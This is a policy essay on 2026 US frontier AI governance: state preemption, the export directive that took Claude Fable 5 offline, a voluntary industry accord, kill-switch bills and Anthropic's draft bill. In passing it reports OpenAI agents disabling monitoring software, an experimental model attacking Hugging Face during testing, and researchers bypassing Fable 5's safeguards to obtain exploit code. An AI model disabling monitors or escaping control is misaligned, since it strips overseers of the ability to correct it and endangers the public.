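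Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He built on the order in June, according to Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI*.

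A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. A court can strike one down if it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety that SB 53 could conflict with. The Justice Department could argue that a state is interfering with interstate trade. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The threat of losing broadband funding might deter a state that needs it, but SB 53 was still in force a year later.

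In March 2026 the White House (2026) published a policy framework asking Congress to pass the statute that the administration lacked. The framework states that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development", a rule that would presumably end both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also asks Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI. National security agencies would need to be able to understand frontier models and plan for their dangers, but developers would have no duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident. If Congress enacted these recommendations as written, the state duties would disappear without any federal duties to replace them.

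The framework would let states keep laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud. California relies on such laws in its lawsuit over OpenAI's tests, but it is asking a judge to change how the company develops models. OpenAI could argue that this amounts to regulating AI development. Congress would have to distinguish general laws from regulation of AI development much more precisely than the White House did.

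There is a good case for a single national rule. Companies train a model once and sell it everywhere, so the strictest large state can set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Complying with different definitions and deadlines also costs money, especially for small companies. For frontier safety, though, there are so far only three state laws, and they are similar. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too.

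This makes the content of a national rule more important than its uniformity. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism". In the same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to put a civilian agency in charge of frontier AI. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

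A federal law that overrode state AI rules without imposing duties of its own would also make a substantive federal standard less likely. Developers want a federal standard partly because it would free them from state rules. If Congress gave them that freedom first, they would have less reason to accept duties in return.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

In his 2 June order, Trump set up a way for the government to test models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA) would develop a classified benchmark with other agencies, and the NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.

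The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. A model that could help design a biological virus, or that had learned to resist correction, might not qualify for review if it was poor at hacking. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order nevertheless builds what a mandatory system would need, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is a fair point, since a regulator with legal powers but no test would have to guess when that had happened. But the benchmark is secret, so developers have little to plan for and the public cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

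### The directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government stopped relying on consent. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defence partners. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June.

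The letter required a licence before Anthropic could export either model or give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to it, even inside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality on the spot.

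Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

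Both were doubtful bases for this order. Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls within weeks, so the court may never rule on whether it had.

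The evidence behind the directive is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government published neither its evidence nor its letter, so outsiders could not check whether it knew of something worse.

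The restrictions ended in two stages. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to receive Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to new models, provide staff and computing power for testing, and warn it promptly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards.

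Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That sounds much like the licensing that Trump had declined to authorise in his order four weeks earlier. It did not formally contradict the order, because section 3(c) limits only its own part of the order and another section preserves agencies' existing powers.

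Bove (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The government then secured the withdrawal within hours because a wilful breach of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. No penalty in the European or state rules would worry an executive as much.

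Export law is still a poor substitute for a safety law, because it controls who receives a technology rather than whether the technology is safe. Under the directive, American citizens could legally have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from foreigners. If the government applied the same power to a dangerous experiment inside a company, it would bar foreign engineers from the work but let their American colleagues continue, even though the model's chance of escaping does not depend on the nationality of the people running it.

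A focus on release can miss what happens during testing, as events at OpenAI that same month show. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Mayer Brown and DW report. The next day, its staff let the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack continue despite a security alert. The model mainly responsible for the attack was not meant for release, so officials watching the launch of GPT-5.6 had no reason to know about it.

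The secrecy of the process was also a problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. It also argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off orders to work with. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

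The government settled on a regular process in August but kept it private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that leading developers agreed to it at a White House meeting. The framework apparently covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The company's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model while the government tests it.

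That last provision is the only part of the federal approach that might directly restrict internal deployment. But a developer could have used the model in its own research for months before submitting it.

Critics who agree on little else disliked the secrecy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". After the June directive, developers may well be unsure what would happen if they declined to take part.

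### What the companies signed in September

The accord of 29 September, officially the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is about a page long. Trump signed it with Amodei for Anthropic, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and three other chief executives: Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

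1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

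This is a sensible design, similar to how banks organise their checks. It also applies to training, which many legal rules do not clearly cover. In the summer, a second-layer team checking that monitoring was switched on might have noticed that OpenAI was not using it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The third layer depends on who chooses the auditor and who sees the results. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that companies can apparently pick their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. Listed American companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the auditor's opinion goes to every shareholder, the law limits the other business an auditor can do with its client, and a public board inspects the auditors. Congress created that board in 2002, after auditors failed to expose fraud at Enron and WorldCom.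 The AI accord has none of these protections, so a company could hire a lenient evaluator and withhold an unfavorable report.

The accord also sets no standard for success. It says controls must be "robust" but doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company must delay a model. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They received no exemption from competition law, so they would still run a legal risk if they used those meetings to agree on a pause.

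Companies face no penalty for breaking the accord because it is not a law and no agency oversees it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The FTC might be able to enforce the accord indirectly, because it has often treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could try the same argument against a company that signed the accord and then hired no evaluator, but it would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not robust.

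The accord changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, because both already used outside evaluators and had a body above management to oversee safety. It could matter more for Meta and xAI, which had scored in the D range in the AI Safety Index. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

By the five questions, the export directive was the only federal measure that gave an outsider power to stop anything:

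| Question | Voluntary review | June directive | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover work before release? | For up to 30 days, mostly for nearly finished models | Only where foreign staff have access | Yes, controls apply during training |
| Does the government learn of trouble in time? | Only if a developer submits the model | It creates no duty to report | It creates no duty to report |
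| Does it say how much risk is too much? | A secret cyber threshold triggers review, but sets no limit on risk | No published standard | No |
| Can someone stop the work? | No | Yes, but only access by foreigners | No outsider can |
| Does a breach cost more than it gains? | No penalty | Probably, with prison possible | No direct penalty |

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord's text is compatible with both views, since it allows that over time it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Opponents in the Senate blocked bills on frontier AI the same month.

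### Why the administration prefers agreements to rules

Trump gives the main reason in the first section of his 2 June order, writing that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". When he announced the accord, he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance also argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

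One practical advantage of an agreement is speed. The EU took years to write its AI Act, yet the act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the Hugging Face attack. The American companies agreed on four layers of oversight within weeks of the worst disclosures, and can revise or abandon them at their next meeting.

Competition with China is the other main argument. The White House justifies preemption by citing a national strategy of "global AI dominance". Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), though the two governments have continued to talk since then. If American developers had to stop for a year while Chinese developers continued, they might lose their lead, and a less careful developer might reach the most dangerous systems first.

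Rivalry with China is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a weak one to most of what the states require. Reporting an incident within 72 hours takes some staff time but does not delay development, and an outside audit can run while development continues. The rivalry is also a reason for stricter security rules, because a rival that stole a finished American model would save the whole cost of training it.

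The administration has taken an active role in some matters it considers national security. By 4 October Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Intelligence officials are well placed to judge what a hostile state could do with a model, but they are used to working in secret. Trahan had objected in August that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

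### How much influence the industry has had

The order of 2 June is the clearest example of industry pressure. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the White House had been ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30.

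CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that the delay and the softer wording support the view that technology executives hold "an astonishing sway" over the White House. The executives got most of what they wanted on that occasion, since 30 days is much closer to 14 than to 90. But ten days later the government imposed controls on one of the industry's biggest companies against its will. Executives seem to have more influence over general rules than over decisions about a particular model that officials believe threatens national security.

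Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It favours a single national standard over separate state laws, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

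The larger sum seems to have achieved little in November's midterm elections. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It also found that AI rarely decided how people voted, so the results are weak evidence of what either side's money achieved. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely as a result, but Trump could still veto it.

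### Whether warnings of danger protect the leading companies

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to closed models, and cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, threaten that business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, describes the resulting suspicion that safety laws could be a convenient way for the big American companies to control the market, since they are warning of danger just as they lose their commercial edge.

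Regulation can protect large companies in at least two ways. First, compliance costs can burden small developers more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would barely notice, but one with $100 million would lose a fifth of its revenue. Second, regulation can impose duties that only closed models can meet. A law that required developers to monitor every use of a model would effectively ban open-weight release, because developers can't monitor what people do with a model on their own computers.

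The American rules so far do little of either. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its fuller duties. The August review appears to leave out open-weight models. Nolan reports that some smaller developers see an advantage in having fewer obstacles, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The review would also miss the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most.

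The leading companies have not behaved like a group that sees regulation as a weapon either. OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 and asked California to strengthen it in 2026, while its president was funding a campaign against separate state laws. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the abilities the company had warned about, and the government responded by cutting off its customers three days after launch. A company that cared only about sales would probably have described the model more modestly.

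Even a self-interested company can be right about what the law should be. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on them, and stood to profit from selling the substitutes. The limits were still necessary, as legislators could establish from atmospheric measurements without trusting DuPont, and the ozone layer is recovering.

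The equivalent for AI is evidence that doesn't come from the companies asking for the rule. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers, and the Australian government can inspect its own Medicare portal. A legislator can also check whether a proposed rule would restrict its sponsor as much as its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, so a law that regulated only release would not affect their biggest advantage. If they also accepted limits on internal deployment, it would be much harder to argue that they want regulation only for their competitors.

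## Proposals to let governments delay or stop a model

In early December 2026, no American safety law allowed an official to stop a frontier developer from training, using or releasing a model. Members of Congress, AI companies and campaign groups had proposed several ways to increase government oversight. The strictest, licensing, would require a developer to get a regulator's approval before going ahead. The mildest would let officials examine a model before release but leave the decision to the developer.

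### What such a law has to decide

A law needs a trigger, a condition that determines which developers or models it covers. One option is training compute, which is easy to calculate before training starts. Capability is more directly related to the danger, but someone has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. A trigger based on use, such as screening job applicants, does not cover a model that does harm inside the company that built it.

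Review can come before training, before internal deployment or before release. A later review gives testers more to examine, but the model has had longer to do damage.

When nobody knows how dangerous a model is, what happens to it depends on who bears the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the US, so doubtful medicines stay off the market. A federal workplace inspector who wants to close a dangerous site, by contrast, must convince a judge, and the site stays open if the evidence is inconclusive. The law must also specify how severe and how likely the harm has to be.

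Finally, the law must set a deadline for the regulator and say what happens if the regulator misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a June proposal for federal rules weak on this point. The proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. If Congress underfunded CAISI, the law would restrain developers less.

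### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act all use training compute as a trigger for regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that lawmakers should instead use the developer's size, measured for example by its yearly spending on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their products change too fast for rules about each one.

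Their main objection to compute thresholds is that compute no longer tracks ability well. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by spending more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also gradually covers ordinary models that nobody meant to regulate.

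Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release, and a regulator must decide which of this compute counts toward the threshold. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's most troubling example, a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the threshold. The successor could be more dangerous than the original model, yet the law might not cover it.

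Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a trigger based directly on dangerous abilities, but think it would come too late for rules meant to discover those abilities. Researchers disagree about how to measure these abilities, which tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A rule for the whole company could also cover practices that are not properties of any model, such as guarding secret methods and watching for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, so their trigger would suit either a disclosure law or a licensing law.

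A spending threshold suits the danger of internal deployment, since it covers a company that spends billions on AI whether or not the company sells anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025, but if AI research makes training much cheaper, a small company might build a dangerous model while spending less than any sensible threshold. A law could keep a capability test as a backstop for such cases.

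The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill of July 2026, combines the two approaches. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly independent audit. Because of the revenue condition, a start-up that has spent billions but sold nothing would apparently avoid the extra duties, as it would under SB 53.

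### Senator Warner's bills

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sponsored two bills in 2026. The Secure AI Development Act, from July, would have made the voluntary federal review compulsory. Its main requirement, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, is that a developer register a frontier model and give the National Security Agency its weights at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The text published by Senator Warner's office (2026) covers a model that performs well, or "could be modified to" perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health.

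The NSA could not have refused permission to release a model. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the agency would only have shared guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions". A developer could therefore have heard that its model was dangerous and released it anyway. Reporting safety incidents would also have been voluntary, according to Senator Warner's office.

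Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, reportedly set stricter deadlines. It would have created an AI Safety Board, required access 45 days before release, and required incidents to be reported within 30 days or 72 hours. The 72-hour deadline would depend on a clear definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials still hadn't settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

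Giving officials access to models before release would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, on 9 July, so a 45-day rule would have given officials a copy by 25 May. But OpenAI never planned to release the experimental model that was mainly responsible, so the rule would not have applied to it.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the second bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He may have done so partly because he was negotiating a broader AI bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The Senate never voted on the bill's contents, so the failure shows only that one senator opposed passing it by unanimous consent.

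*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader draft bill that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. That bill had also stalled, and by late September it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

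Opponents objected to preemption and also disagreed over who should set the standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding standards, and they wanted models to be independently examined before both internal and external deployment. They also wanted federal law to set minimum requirements that states could add to.

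### Kill switches

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler bill that would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency "kill switch". Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) calls it the AI Emergency Button Act. Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the bill in mid-September, but Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. According to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026), Paul cited the bill's risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. He had a point about procedure, because unanimous consent would have skipped most of the scrutiny that exposes bad drafting.

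A way to shut down a model is useful only if someone knows when to use it and has the authority to do so. OpenAI could have ended its evaluation on 27 June, but its on-call staff chose to let it continue. A House bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Congressman Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would also give the Secretary of Homeland Security the authority to order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

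Engineers would have to put a kill switch where the model could not interfere with it, since OpenAI's agents have already disabled monitoring software. Cutting the power or network connection to a data centre is harder for a model to prevent than stopping a program. Neither method would affect a copy that someone had stolen or downloaded. A kill switch is a sensible emergency measure, but governments would need other rules to help them detect an emergency.

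### The draft Anthropic took to Congress

Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the newspaper's account, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the section on courts. Together they show how the government could stop a model:

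1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it must tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. Commerce may ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and must make its own detailed case.
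4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

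Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold from California law (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). The numbers do match those in California's SB 53, but that law uses them to define which risks a company's safety plan must address, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. The word "imminent" makes that limit much tighter. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers but requires a "foreseeable and material risk" (Office of Representative Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

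Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. This is slightly unfair, since the judge would already have considered the danger in deciding whether it met the threshold. But because the threshold comes first, the judge would disregard a danger just below it, no matter how little harm a delay would do.

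Critics also objected to the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would set licensing requirements for them, whereas under Anthropic's draft they could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". There is good evidence for this worry from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay their auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. Congress could adopt all three changes for AI evaluators without hiring AI researchers.

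Sources disagree about how much existing power the draft would remove. Politico reported that it would forbid any other federal department, agency or officer to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Hashim says the draft was also written to prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. If so, it might have ruled out an injunction like the one Florida wants against OpenAI.

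Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, because the government had taken Claude Fable 5 offline in June with an unpublished letter and no hearing. Cimino argued that officials could abuse a power to halt models, but he agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised clearer wording that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had told lawmakers it would rewrite the preemption section. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

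### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Dario Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of legislation in his November essay. He wants the legislation to include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that developers can build it safely.

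The newest idea is the speed limit, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. A wait would give people time to find a flaw in one model before the flaw passed to the next.

The wait would limit the speed of this process. Even if training took no time, a developer could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The wait would also apply to every developer, whereas Anthropic's 14-day trial binds only Anthropic. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common pace reduced the danger far more than one lab slowing down alone, though the best common pace was much slower than the pace these waits would allow.

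Lawmakers would have trouble defining "significantly more powerful". A developer could improve its model in many small steps, none of them large enough to start the waiting period. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that a future model could keep learning after release, in which case its training might have no end date. The existing model could also continue doing research during the waiting period.

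Nobody outside a company can see which model is doing its research, so the speed limit depends on embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly has at least two inspectors working full-time at each operating nuclear power plant, with free access to the site. The commission pays them and moves them after at most seven years to keep them from growing too close to the operator. An AI evaluator with that kind of access could have heard about OpenAI's alert of 27 June on the day it happened. But the access protects the public much less if the developer pays the evaluator and a confidentiality agreement bars the evaluator from telling the government.

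The principles are stronger than the October draft, particularly on internal deployment. Anthropic may not have changed its mind, because Cimino said in October that it was still working out whether it could turn its ideas on pacing into law. But Congress tends to work from an existing draft, and the detailed text Anthropic gave it was the weaker October draft.

### A model with a disputed 1% risk

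A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of standard matters. An evaluator thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a new model will escape control in its first year and kill a million people, while the developer thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. Both have seen the same test results, and no further test will settle the question before the planned release.

If the evaluator is right, the model will cause 10,000 deaths on average. US regulators often value preventing a death at about $13 million, which makes the expected loss $130 billion. If the developer is right, the average is 10 deaths, or $130 million. Suppose a three-month delay would remove the danger and cost $7.6 billion, the revenue Anthropic would lose if its growth stopped for that long. The delay is worth about 17 times its cost on the evaluator's estimate, and about 2% of its cost on the developer's.

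A regulator who could weigh these losses would order the delay even if it thought the evaluator had only a 6% chance of being right. Under Anthropic's October draft, the case might never reach a judge, because the evaluator has to report a risk only if it is imminent, and a 1% chance spread over a year probably isn't. If Commerce did go to court, the judge would have to settle a scientific dispute without deferring to either the department or the evaluator, and the model would stay on sale unless the government won. The draft would make it much easier to stop a near-certain cyberattack that seriously injured 51 people than a 1% chance of a million deaths.

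Amodei's principles would require a delay of 60 to 90 days before the model could be used to help with research, whichever estimate was right. The advantage of a fixed delay is that nobody would have to prove anything. Congress's rules for audits and pacing would determine whether the developer could sell the model in the meantime.

Under licensing, the developer would have to convince the regulator, so the model would stay off the market until somebody produced better evidence. That is the right result if the evaluator's estimate is reasonable. But a guess of 1% risk is easy to make and hard to disprove, so a regulator that accepted every such guess would never approve anything. A licensing law would have to say what evidence is enough, and there is no standard for acceptable risk on which to base that.

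One compromise between licensing and the October draft is to let the government take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz wants this done under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge in court. Workplace safety law has a limited version of this. A judge can order an immediate halt without hearing the employer, but only for five days. Congress could let an agency halt an AI model for two or three weeks on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The agency would also need a lower standard than imminent danger, or it would lose most cases as soon as the first halt ended.

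### What the British institute can and cannot do

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models without any of these powers. The government founded it in 2023 and recruited researchers from leading AI companies. It has examined many frontier models before release, but it relies on agreements with the developers. It has no legal right to demand a model and cannot stop a release. When Anthropic reportedly declined to submit its latest model before release in September 2026, the institute could not compel it to.

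A law like Warner's July bill would give the institute access to models but not the power to delay or stop them. If the institute found that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, it could warn the company, ministers and the public, but the company would still decide what to do.

One advantage of the British institute's lack of power is that a developer may speak more openly to scientists who can't punish it. The United States separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't regulate airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Britain, where no body can currently stop a model, could likewise keep its institute as an expert adviser and give that power to another body.

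### Objections to approval before release

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, which is enough reason to stop some releases, but they cannot show that a model is safe. An approved model could still be dangerous, and people might trust it more than they should. A regulator can also check things that do not depend on the model's honesty, such as whether monitoring is on, how well the company protects the weights, and what happened after earlier alerts. Approval should rest on all of this evidence and lapse if new evidence contradicts it.

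One objection to requiring approval is that it protects large companies, because established models face less competition while newcomers wait for permission. A spending threshold of $1 billion exempts most small firms, and companies above it can afford to apply. The objection is more serious for open-weight developers, who could not comply if a regulator required them to monitor every use. Some open-weight models may be too dangerous to release, but a law should require evidence of that danger rather than assume it.

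Regulators currently lack the staff to review frontier models. The EU began enforcement with 36 people in its model evaluation unit, and people who understand these models can earn far more at the companies that build them. Industry fees could help regulators hire more. Since 1992 the US medicines regulator has hired reviewers with fees from drug companies, which accepted the fees because they wanted faster decisions. AI developers would have the same reason to pay only if they had to wait for a review to finish before releasing a model. A regulator that depends on these fees may become too eager to please the companies, so Congress should set the fees by law rather than let companies negotiate them.

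Requiring national approval could push some AI work abroad. A developer could not avoid Warner's July bill by moving, because the duty applied to putting a model on the American market. Rebuilding the data centres elsewhere would also take years, and many staff would refuse to go. Internal research is easier to move, so a company could run its most dangerous experiments in a country with no rules and sell only the finished product in the United States. National approval cannot control work in other countries, but it would still reduce the danger from the companies that stay, which today include most of the leading ones.

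### Answers to the five questions

The table treats Warner's two bills together, and combines Kennedy's bill with the House bill on kill switches.

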